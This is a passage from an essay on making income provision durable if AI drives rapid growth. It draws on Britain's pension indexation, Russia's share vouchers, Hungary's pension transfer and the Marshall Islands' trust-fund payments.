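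Automatic adjustment for inflation preserves what a benefit can buy, but does not ensure that recipients share in growth. From 1980 Britain raised its basic state pension with prices instead of earnings, and the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth before the government restored the earnings link in 2011. If AI produced rapid growth, the same rule would open a much wider gap in far less time.

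### Shares and trust funds

Shared ownership is meant to make provision harder to take away, but it can fail if people sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money or did not know what the vouchers were worth. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate holdings of universal basic capital. That rule protects people from poor bargains, but a share that its owner cannot sell is close to a right to a yearly payment, which a government can change.

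Governments have also taken individual accounts. In 2010 and 2011, Hungary pressed about three million people to move their private pension savings to the state, and nearly all of them did. Owning an account still has some advantages over receiving a benefit, because confiscation is more visible than a missed inflation adjustment and owners can sue. Since ownership depends on votes and courts, it works best as an addition to them.

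The newest national scheme, which the Marshall Islands began in November 2025, pays every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund. If 40,000 people receive it, the payments would cost $32 million a year, more than a tenth of the country's GDP. The country holds the fund, worth about $1.3 billion, under an agreement with the United States, partly as compensation for American nuclear tests. The payments would take about 2.5% of the fund each year, which good investment returns could sustain, although the fund has other commitments.

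Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a UBI. The Marshall Islands may become the first, though its payment is too small to live on. Local taxpayers have little reason to resent the payment, since most of the money came from abroad, but few countries could finance a UBI this way. The country's next general election is due in November 2027.
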